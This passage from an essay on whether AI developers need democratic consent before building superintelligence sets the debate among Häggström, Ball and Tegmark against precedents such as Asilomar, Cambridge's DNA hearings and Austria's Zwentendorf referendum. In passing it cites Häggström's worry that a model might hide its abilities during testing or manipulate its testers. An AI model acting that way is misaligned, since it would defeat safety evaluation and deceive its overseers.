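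Nobody can settle this dispute by counting past cases, but the argument doesn't depend on the risk being high. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. By the same arithmetic, Ball's 0.01% amounts to 800,000 deaths. A 0.01% risk is also roughly an American's annual chance of dying in a traffic accident, which governments take seriously enough to license every driver.

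Häggström is wary of multiplying very small probabilities by enormous harms, and he agrees that some risks are too small to matter. If a new model had one chance in 10^30 of ending civilisation, its maker would need nobody's permission, because people run larger risks of starting a catastrophe whenever they cross the street. It is hard to decide where to draw the line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws it at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström replies that such risks add up. If every new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

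Aaronson offers his 2% threshold as a personal judgement, and others may set theirs far lower. If reasonable people differ this much about how much danger to accept, a chief executive's tolerance cannot settle the matter for everyone else.

### Why a risk might need permission

Häggström asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and the driver would be wrong to jump anyway. Häggström acknowledges that superintelligence could bring far greater benefits than five saved minutes, but it also endangers billions of people instead of four, and nobody knows the odds. Unlike the driver, its developers have not asked the people they would put at risk.

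History seems to count against this reasoning, because inventors have hardly ever asked for the public's consent. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post supporting the Statement on Superintelligence, doubted that any technology from fire to the mobile phone had ever met the Statement's conditions. In his debate with Tegmark, Ball said that in America, companies usually build something, people gain experience with it, courts award damages when it hurts someone, and standards follow. He thinks that officials who write standards before anyone has that experience tend to write bad ones.

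Tegmark agreed that this had worked for cars, which came before seat belts and speed limits. He argued that it stops working when a single mistake is unacceptable, which is why people may not buy hydrogen bombs even if they promise to be careful. When Ball pointed out that companies are already liable for the harm they cause, Tegmark asked whom they would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball conceded that lawsuits work poorly for the worst outcomes.

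Tegmark has the stronger argument in this exchange, but his examples support regulation more than consent, since Americans never voted on who may own a hydrogen bomb. A better reply to the argument from history is that past behaviour doesn't establish a right. Before the first atomic test in 1945, three Manhattan Project physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The project exploded the bomb anyway without asking the public, and few people would now recommend making decisions that way.

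Using a developer's products is not consent to its building superintelligence, although a developer with more than a billion users might claim otherwise. Someone who pays for help with spreadsheets has agreed only to that. People who have never used a chatbot would face the same danger as customers, and customers cannot escape it by cancelling a subscription. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume rejected a similar argument, that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He wrote that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

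Companies have also asked some users for their views. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, describes how Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, had about 1,000 Americans help revise the principles that guide Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic decided what to do with the answers, and Lovely considers such exercises little more than market research. That is slightly unfair, since this one did influence a model, but he is right that participants could suggest changes to the model but had no way to say they didn't want it.

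### Lives lost by waiting

Waiting for permission could also kill people, if superintelligence would have cured their diseases. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Each year of delay would then result in 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, a 0.075% chance of extinction would kill the same number on average, so a year's delay would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. That seems easy if Häggström's double-digit estimate is right, but it is impossible on Ball's estimate, which puts the entire risk at only 0.01%.

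Tegmark thinks that waiting would sacrifice less than it seems to, because developers could keep building less dangerous tools in the meantime. His examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps researchers find drugs, and self-driving cars, which he thinks could soon save over a million lives a year. How much is lost depends on which systems have to wait. Ball worries that a legal definition of superintelligence would also cover a system that solved the great open problems of mathematics and sped up medicine without threatening anyone. Scher and colleagues admit that the low limits in their draft treaty would prevent some beneficial AI.

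The consent argument may also apply to people who might die waiting for superintelligence, since they have not agreed to wait. But most people see a moral difference between exposing someone to a new danger and failing to give them a cure that does not exist yet. Someone who judges actions only by their results will reject that difference and go back to comparing the numbers. Even then, the numbers are mainly a reason to vote for building it. Seriously ill people and their families could make that case to other voters, who might well agree.

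### What a majority can decide for everyone

Doctors need each patient's informed consent. If developers needed the same from each person they put at risk, any one of 8 billion people could stop superintelligence and almost every other large project. Häggström quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who objects that anything less should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

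Häggström concludes that the medical rule fits large engineering projects badly, but that AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". He argues briefly that even if everything went well, superintelligence would upend work and transform society, and that it seems unjust to do that to people without asking them. He doesn't explain why a majority's agreement should count for those who voted no. The usual explanation is that everyone has to live with the same outcome, so some people won't get what they want, and majority rule gives each person an equal say in the choice.

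That explanation is weaker here than in an ordinary election. People who lose an election can win the next one, and in most democracies courts protect their basic rights in the meantime. Nobody could reverse an extinction. If 51% of the world voted yes, a developer would risk the lives of nearly 4 billion people who had refused. Requiring two-thirds would still leave up to 2.7 billion. A majority cannot consent to that risk on other people's behalf, so the consent clause may well be too weak.

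This objection does little to weaken the clause, because a project that more than half the public opposes fails the standard whether that standard is half, two-thirds or everyone. The clause commits a developer only to not building until a majority agrees, and it does not imply that a majority's agreement would make building right.

Voters may also understand very little of what they are deciding. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) describes "existential fatigue", in which overloaded people stop thinking about dangers that seem remote. Ball pointed out that America's founders distrusted raw democratic will and balanced it with deliberative bodies. But ignorance undermines consent more than refusal, just as a patient who doesn't understand an operation can refuse it but cannot validly agree to it. Voters' ignorance is therefore a good reason to hold a citizens'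 assembly and a long campaign, but not to leave the decision to a company that expects to profit from it.

Ball more specifically feared that people would refuse for the wrong reasons. He said he would not worry much if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But he thought a panel including trade unions and other interests might block a safe and useful model because it would eliminate jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen.

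Blocking superintelligence for reasons that experts don't approve of would be a failure for a safety regulator but not for a consent rule, since people who are entitled to refuse don't need experts to approve their reasons. Tegmark said that the Statement's own signers had very different motives. Admiral Mullen saw losing control of AI as a threat to national security, Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders disliked the idea of workers living on handouts, and religious leaders feared for human dignity. A rule that counted only the first of these motives would be a safety test rather than a consent requirement.

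### Whether somebody has already agreed

Elected governments know what the companies are building and have not stopped them. A developer could argue that this is how a democracy gives permission. Ball's theory of government would support this argument. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the people feeling an impulse first and the state then responding.

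Nobody with authority seems to have decided whether to permit superintelligence. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, complains that the companies say only government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American legislation on AI has largely stalled. Legislators' silence could plausibly count as permission for a new kind of phone, because they can act once they see its effects, but this is much less plausible for superintelligence, which they might be unable to undo.

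American voters gave the Democrats both houses of Congress in November 2026. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy quoted by Stanton, thinks they were sending a message that they are unhappy about AI. But they had many other reasons for their choices too. Häggström's test is an election in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it. In 2025 he thought no country had come close.

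Congress could change this by voting on superintelligence directly, although another of Stanton's experts expects Trump to veto any regulation. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training as well as public releases, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. An agency with that power could refuse permission only on the grounds that a model posed an unacceptable risk, not because the public didn't want it built.

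### The argument of November 2026

Late that month, AI executives argued in public about whether people should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembled the case for self-driving cars, which holds that once a machine is demonstrably safer than a human driver, insisting on the human causes avoidable deaths. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

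Ball had been making a related point since October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he said the industry had largely accepted a future run by machines because people thought it was inevitable rather than good. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and stated that the views were his own. His position shows that a person can oppose a ban on superintelligence and still insist that humans stay in charge.

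Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said it was absurd to attribute to him the idea that people should surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports his view that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he thinks the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI.

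Lovely replied within hours that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology at all. "No one voted for this", he wrote. He also noted that Amodei's company may finish the technology long before the institutions that are supposed to govern it exist, if Amodei's own predictions are right. In September Amodei told CBS that he could imagine some form of joint oversight by democratic governments, but that it would be "the work of years". Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

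The philosopher Émile Torres had made a broader attack in September in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. Torres recalls Altman saying in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board. OpenAI never did so. Torres argues that companies are imposing "a form of tyranny" when they promise a flourishing democracy after superintelligence but deny people a say over whether to build it.

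Both critics also predict that the public would vote no. This is less certain than they suggest, because many people's answers in polls depend on whether superintelligence would be safe. Torres relies heavily on surveys showing that people dislike today's AI, and says companies should have sought consent even for ordinary chatbots. The consent argument doesn't cover chatbots, because a bad one does not endanger everyone and governments can regulate it afterwards.

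But their central criticism is sound, and Amodei's own principle supports it. If an autocrat may not rule people without their agreement, however efficiently, it is hard to see why a company may decide for them that superintelligence should exist. Amodei can fairly reply that his company obeys the law and is asking for stricter laws, which makes him a better citizen than a developer that lobbies against all regulation. But obeying the law doesn't mean the public has agreed.

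### Ball's case against conditional bans

Ball's best-known objection is to any ban that lasts until superintelligence is shown to be safe. He argues that researchers can only learn whether it is safe by building at least large parts of it and testing them in a confined setting. A ban would therefore need an exception for some approved group, which would have a monopoly, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel". His worst fear is tyranny, in which a few people control an overwhelming tool of force, a protected middle class lives off its privileges, and everyone else has little power over their own lives.

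In his reply, Mowshowitz summarises Ball as offering a choice between building superintelligence about as soon as possible and giving unchecked power to a global organisation, and he doesn't believe these are the only options. He sees the Statement as a way to create common knowledge, so that people who oppose a rush to superintelligence learn how many others do too, and he thinks detailed policies can come later. He also rejects requiring proof that a superintelligence is safe, because he thinks such proof is impossible and the aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things.

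Mowshowitz is right that people may object to something before they have drafted a law against it. But he doesn't answer Ball's question of who would do the dangerous research under a ban. Scher and colleagues do address the danger of tyranny, admitting that their treaty would create some openings for authoritarian rule but judging these to be smaller than the ones on the present course. Nobody has seen either future, so Ball could reasonably judge the opposite.

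The consent clause largely avoids the problem Ball fears, because it does not require proof of safety and a promise by one company gives nobody a monopoly. The problem becomes relevant again if voters approve a single named project, since its builder would then have a mandate that its rivals lacked. Voters could avoid this by approving conditions that any developer could meet.

Voters would still want to know whether the system was safe, and Ball is right that the evidence would be incomplete. Häggström adds that testers cannot try every situation, that a clever enough model may hide its abilities during tests, and that a model dangerously good at manipulation could manipulate the testers. But if nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without running the risk, the case for asking the public first becomes stronger. Doctors ask people before enrolling them in a drug trial because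 nobody yet knows what the drug will do.

### Agreement from one or two countries

The United States and China are the countries most likely to build superintelligence. Even if every citizen of both voted for it, about four-fifths of humanity would have had no say. Those people would face the same danger but might see little of the benefit. The countries that built superintelligence first could also forbid others to build it, much as the first nuclear powers discouraged others from acquiring the bomb. This might leave the excluded countries permanently behind in science, medicine and industry, whereas a country without nuclear weapons can still invent things and grow rich.

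A majority has some claim to decide for a minority in the same country because both have the vote, the same courts and a share in the public finances, but an American majority has no such claim over Nigerians. Countries often harm foreigners without asking them, for instance by burning coal, but other governments can bargain over coal for decades while the damage builds up. They might have no such time with superintelligence. The argument therefore requires agreement from the rest of the world, whether through the global half of a double majority or through treaties that other governments are free to reject.

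### The versions that survive

No developer may impose a substantial risk of extinction on people when most of them have not accepted it. This holds across a wide range of risk estimates, and weakens only if the risk is so small that the lives lost by waiting clearly outweigh it, as might be the case with Ball's figure. Requiring every individual's consent would be too strict, because it would forbid nearly everything. But majority consent isn't enough to make building superintelligence right, at least while the risk of extinction is substantial, because the minority never accepted that risk.

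People who agree with Ball about the risk can still accept a milder argument based on power. Ball expects AI to challenge the structure of the nation-state, and a change of that size seems to need a public decision, even if nobody dies. But an elected legislature could make that decision by an ordinary vote, as legislatures do for wars and constitutional reforms, so this argument does not by itself require a direct majority of the public.

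A developer that accepts the argument from risk should word its promise so that a yes vote is necessary but not sufficient for building superintelligence. It could add that it will not treat a yes as a defence if the system harms people, or as a reason to ignore its own safety staff. Otherwise the developer might use the public's agreement as an excuse to take risks it would not have dared to take alone.

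## Earlier promises to wait and promises not to build in secret

Scientists and governments have tried versions of both clauses before. Biologists have twice agreed to postpone experiments they already knew how to do. Austria built a nuclear power station and then asked its voters whether to switch it on. The Soviet Union joined a treaty against biological weapons but continued a secret weapons programme until the early 1990s. The people involved faced many of the choices that a developer of superintelligence would face, although superintelligence differs from these technologies in important ways.

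### The two conditions for gene-edited babies

Gene editing means changing the DNA of a living cell at a chosen point. An edit to a patient's blood cells affects only that patient, but an edit to an embryo is heritable, because the resulting child can pass it on to their own children. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly accurate editing tool that dates from 2012, made heritable editing a practical possibility within a few years.

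In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The organising committee concluded that any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application" (National Academies, *On Human Gene Editing*, 2015). Laboratory research on embryos could continue, provided nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The committee also wanted scientists and governments to revisit the matter regularly as knowledge and opinion changed.

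Some of the committee's reasons would also apply to superintelligence. Edits would be hard to remove once they had entered the human population, and they would not stay within one country. The committee's two conditions are also the closest precedent for the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. They have the same weakness, because the committee did not explain how to recognise a broad societal consensus or whether it had to exist in one country or everywhere.

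The committee also could not enforce anything. No laboratory had signed its statement, so it was a demand rather than a promise. Nobody was responsible for checking whether scientists complied. The committee proposed a permanent international forum, but only to discuss the subject and advise governments.

### He Jiankui's secret experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, did not wait for either condition to be met. In 2018 he used CRISPR on embryos from couples in which the man had HIV, hoping to disable a gene that the virus usually needs to enter human cells. One of the women gave birth to twin girls that autumn. Fertility clinics could already protect such children by washing the father's sperm, so the experiment exposed the twins to the risks of editing for very little medical gain.

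The experiment also broke Chinese rules. In 2003 the health ministry had prohibited editing embryos for reproduction, according to a CBS report summarised in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. But officials could not enforce the rule against work they did not know about. The court that tried He Jiankui found that his team had forged its ethics approval. He also did not enter the experiment in China's public registry of clinical trials until 8 November 2018, long after it had begun.

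Antonio Regalado, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, exposed the work. He found the registry documents and published the story on 25 November, two days before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. He Jiankui then announced the births in online videos and defended his work at the summit. The organisers called his claim deeply disturbing. Their closing statement, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), notes that the first summit had already judged such work irresponsible.

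Several American scientists had known about the plan or the pregnancy for months. The Associated Press later reported that one of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, had written to He Jiankui that he disapproved and would rather not be kept informed, but Mello remained an adviser to He Jiankui's company until the story broke. People who learn in confidence of a breach may disapprove and still do nothing, particularly if nobody has told them where to report it. A developer could name an outside body in its promise and require employees and advisers to report any hidden project to it.

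On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) puts the number of edited babies at three, one more than he had announced. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) reports that the trial was held in secret and that the authorities banned him from reproductive medicine for life.

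The punishment was severe enough to frighten other scientists, and nobody appears to have announced another such birth since. But the 2003 rule carried no criminal penalty, so the court had to use a general medical offence. China added a specific offence to its criminal code in 2021. Punishment after the event was tolerable because the experiment directly affected only three children and their descendants, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligence could affect everyone.

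### How a consensus became a discussion

The safety condition has survived better than the consensus condition. In 2017 a report from the US National Academies dropped broad societal consensus as a requirement and concluded that trials for serious diseases could be acceptable under strict oversight, with continuing public input. A 2020 report from the American academies and Britain's Royal Society recommended that each country hold an extensive public dialogue before deciding. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers said that safety evidence was still missing and that "societal discussion and policy debate" had not finished, as quoted in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

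A requirement for public discussion, unlike one for consensus, can be met while most people are still opposed. The public lost its veto gradually over several reports, without any announcement, probably because none of the people writing them could say what would count as a consensus. A promise to wait for "strong public buy-in" on superintelligence could be weakened in the same way. A developer would find it harder to explain away a promise that specified a majority.

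Supporters of embryo editing have begun to suggest that the public already agrees with them. Undark reports that Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, posted favourable Pew Research Center results when he announced that he wanted to invest in the field. Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur, showed an audience a 2020 Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would otherwise have at birth. But majorities in 16 of those countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, even though the treatment depends on that research, so people on either side can quote the answer that suits them.

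Sam Riedijk, a Dutch psychologist who runs public dialogues on heritable editing, also criticizes such surveys. Her group reviewed ten years of public opinion studies on the subject and found that participants were mostly white and highly educated, and were usually asked which uses they approved of but not why. Someone who approves of editing for "serious disease" may be thinking of very different diseases from those meant by a company that quotes the answer.

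### Start-ups that promise to work in the open

By 2025 at least three American start-ups wanted to develop embryo editing. One of them, Manhattan Project, made a promise that resembles the secrecy clause. Cathy Tie, who was launching the company, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions".

The company, which also went by Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026. Tie blamed a conflict between its founders. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that her co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, blamed a separately governed entity of the same name in the Cayman Islands, which she said had "confounded the open and transparent mission" of the company. This is one founder's account of a dispute, but an AI developer could easily set up a similar entity, so a promise about superintelligence should cover subsidiaries, sister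 companies and anyone else to whom the developer lends its models or chips.

Tie immediately founded a successor, Origin Genomics, which says it will operate only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that by September the company was trying to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Other companies have looked abroad. Preventive, in which Armstrong has invested, has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. A founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras.

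In response, three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called in May 2025 for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing, citing a lack of safety evidence and of ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). They repeated the call that November, after news reports about the start-ups, in *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (ISCT, 2025). The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*) and is meant to guide national legislatures.

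A clause of about 100 words in the federal budget holds back American companies. Congress has included it every year for about a decade, and it stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves edited embryos. Ben Hurlbut, a scholar of science and society quoted by Undark, thinks the clause has "held a line" while people discuss whether the ban should be permanent. The clause has to pass again each year, so opponents need only persuade Congress to leave it out once. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main editing tools, also forbids its licensees by contract to use them for heritable changes.

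Research has since moved closer to what the 2015 statement forbids. In June 2026 a team at Columbia University led by Dieter Egli reported that it had edited human embryos with a more precise method than He Jiankui's, without intending to start a pregnancy. The statement does not forbid that. But Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*) that American academic laboratories had kept to a "gentleman's agreement" to limit such work, and that the team may have broken it. Egli answers that the first aim was knowledge, and that the toxicity his team found would not be justified without a medical need. Nobody wrote such an agreement down, which leaves room to disagree about whether the team broke one.

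### The pause of 1974 and the meeting at Asilomar

The scientists who ran the 2015 summit were following the example of a 1974 letter about recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. The summit's chairman, David Baltimore, and one of its members, Paul Berg, had signed that letter. In 2015 the two men put their names first on a letter about gene editing, in what Gizmodo calls "a direct echo" of the earlier one.

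In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert foreign genes into bacteria. Some worried about *E. coli*, the bacterium they mostly used, because a version of it lives in the human gut. If a strain carrying a cancer virus or a gene for a toxin escaped the laboratory, it might spread. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in which they agreed to put off two types of experiment and asked scientists everywhere to do the same. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

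Unlike the 2015 statement, this was a promise in the strict sense, because the signers were giving up their own experiments. Nobody inspected laboratories, but biologists in the field mostly knew each other and depended on the same few funding agencies and journals, so a scientist who broke the pause could hardly have published the results. No breach in open science seems to have come to light.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, scientists would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much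 of the research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

The public had no vote at Asilomar. A few lawyers spoke, and journalists could attend if they agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. The participants treated the problem as technical and set aside biological warfare and the ethics of altering people, which helped them reach agreement in four days. But most of the people deciding how much risk to accept wanted to do the experiments, and a developer that judges its own safeguards is in the same position.

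Commercial pressure soon tested the new rules. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to copy the gene for insulin, a potentially valuable drug, used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material, repeated the work with an approved carrier and told the public nothing until the journal *Science* reported the breach that September. The 1974 pause had been easier to keep because it came before anyone had founded a company to sell the results.

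James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the alarm had been a mistake, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s as no evidence of harm appeared. Waiting probably delayed some useful medicine. But the signers could not have known in 1974 that the danger was small, and they paused certain experiments for only about seven months to learn more.

### Laypeople judge the experiments in Cambridge

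Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say that the public had not had at Asilomar. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, P3 being the third of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. P3 laboratories restrict access and keep their air pressure low so that air flows inwards. After a local newspaper reported the plan, the city council held public hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976, before overflowing audiences.

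The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, opened by asking Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because he and most others in the room did not understand its abbreviations. MIT's film of the hearings, *Hypothetical Risk*, includes his remarks. At the second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" pause on experiments at the two highest levels, P3 and P4.

Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), an article by a group of radical scientists, welcomed the public debate but criticised how the city had run it. The group said that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. It also objected that the pause left out experiments the NIH classed as less dangerous, although that classification did not yet rest on any measurement of risk. A superintelligence developer that picks the witnesses, or decides which of its systems count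 as dangerous, can similarly influence the result without interfering with the vote.

The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. He explained his choice in a letter to the council (Sullivan 1976). Some people had suggested mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted scientists. He rejected that idea because scientists were the ones quarrelling about the danger, and it would be extremely difficult to find experts who had not already made up their minds.

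Sullivan therefore appointed nine residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor, an infectious disease doctor and a university researcher in environmental policy. They could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and reports. Sullivan also asked the universities to send the city their safety committees' minutes and to let the health commissioner attend the meetings.

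The board, by then down to eight members, spent 75 hours hearing at least 35 people and another 25 hours deliberating (The Harvard Crimson, *Testing 'God's Law'*). In January 1977 it unanimously reported that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Vellucci wanted to extend the pause by 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30 (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*). The council later voted down his amendment to ban the research altogether (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

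The final law passed on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) shows how much a small city could add to a voluntary code:

- A city committee would review every proposed project and visit the laboratories.
- It would set up a way for laboratory staff to report violations.
- Each institution's own safety committee would include a member of the community with no ties to the institution.
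- A laboratory that broke the rules would pay $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close it.
- Nobody in the city could do experiments that needed more containment than P3.

The ordinance covered every laboratory in Cambridge, including those that took no NIH money and so had no duty to follow the NIH's guidelines. The possibility of closure mattered much more than the fine, which was a small sum for Harvard even in 1977.

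Cambridge is the most encouraging precedent for a citizens' assembly on superintelligence. People with no training in genetics understood a technical dispute well enough to reach a decision that both the council and the universities accepted. The process ended about seven months after the vote to pause. The hearings may also have helped the industry, since companies like to know the rules before they build. Scientists quoted in GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) credit the hearings with making the city a global centre of biotechnology, though that seems a little generous because Harvard and MIT were already there.

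The board differed from an assembly in that Sullivan chose its members himself instead of drawing lots. Its authority ended at the city boundary. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert needed a P4 laboratory, which Cambridge did not allow, to work on the human insulin gene. He and his team flew to England with their materials and borrowed a laboratory at Porton Down, a military research centre. They went openly and broke no rule. A developer refused permission in one country could likewise move its work to another, unless its promise applied wherever it worked.

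### Austria votes on a finished reactor

Cambridge voted before Harvard's new laboratory was running, but Austria did not vote until its first nuclear power station was complete. Construction began at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream from Vienna, in April 1972, and by 1978 the plant needed only permission to start.

Nobody had promised the public a vote. *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf* (Martinovsky, 2012) explains that the governing Social Democrats still opposed a referendum in early 1978, and that the plant already met the legal requirements for starting up. But a government information campaign had backfired when local anti-nuclear groups joined in a national organisation and used the campaign to spread their own arguments. In Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998), the political scientist Herbert Gottweis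 describes how the Social Democrats, who would otherwise have had to take sole responsibility for starting the reactor, returned to the opponents' earlier idea of a referendum.

The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, then made the vote partly about himself by hinting that he might resign if he lost. This gave supporters of the conservative opposition a second reason to vote no, and their party, which had been vague about nuclear power, turned against the plant. *1974–1978*, an account by Austria's museum of contemporary history (hdgö), reports that party members became particularly active after the hint.

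On 5 November 1978 Austrians rejected the law that would have allowed the plant to operate. *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*, an encyclopedia article, gives the full count as 1,606,777 against and 1,576,709 in favour, or 50.47% to 49.53%, on a turnout of 64%. The interior minister had announced slightly different totals that night, 1,606,308 and 1,576,839, according to *The year 1978*, a page on the plant's website. The final margin was 30,068 votes, so the reactor would have started if about 15,000 no voters had voted yes. Some of those who voted no must have been voting mainly against Kreisky. He did not resign, and the following year he won the best result in his party's history.

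The vote was legally binding, and that December parliament banned nuclear power. Supporters kept trying to reverse the decision. They organised a petition in 1980, opponents organised another, and neither changed anything. The owners maintained the plant until March 1985, when they agreed to wind up the company and began to sell the fuel rods. The Chernobyl disaster ended the argument a year later. *After the referendum*, also from the plant's website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or €1.02 billion. That figure includes upkeep after the vote and the cost of winding up the company, so Austria had spent somewhat less by the day of the vote.

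Asking so late wasted money that an earlier no would have saved. It also put strong pressure on voters to say yes, because they were now deciding whether to write off a finished power station rather than choosing between two ways of generating electricity. Slightly more than half still voted no, but the margin was less than one percentage point, so it would be rash to expect the same result every time.

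One advantage of a late vote is that people know what they are voting on. Austrians had heard little about nuclear power in 1972, but by 1978 they had argued about it for years. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist quoted by Undark, explains the general problem, which philosophers of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still govern it easily but do not know enough to govern it well. By the time they understand it, it may be too widespread to change.

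Austria could safely vote after its reactor was built because a reactor that has never run is harmless. The owners could close it and sell the parts. For superintelligence, the equivalent is a finished data centre where training has not begun. Rejection at that point would cost a developer less than it cost Austria, in proportion to the investment, because the company could use the same chips for weaker models or rent them out. If the developer asked only after training, voters would face the same kind of pressure as Austrians did, but far stronger.

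### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention tests the other clause, the promise not to build in secret. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and to destroy any weapons they already have.

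The treaty provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself. The Soviet government had long refused to let foreigners inspect its territory. American leaders accepted the lack of inspections partly because they thought biological weapons were of little use to a country that had nuclear ones. President Richard Nixon had already given up the American programme unilaterally in 1969.

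The Soviet leadership moved in the opposite direction after signing the treaty. In 1973 and 1974 it created Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did some of this work, which made the cover more convincing, but its main purpose was to develop weapons for the Ministry of Defence. It came to employ tens of thousands of people at institutes and factories across the country. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how eminent Soviet biologists persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would make better weapons possible.

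One of the programme's aims was to produce dangerous bacteria that resisted antibiotics. In 1974, Berg and his colleagues had asked the world's scientists to put off this kind of experiment. Their pause worked among biologists who wanted to publish and win grants, but it did not restrain a secret military programme whose scientists could earn promotion without publishing.

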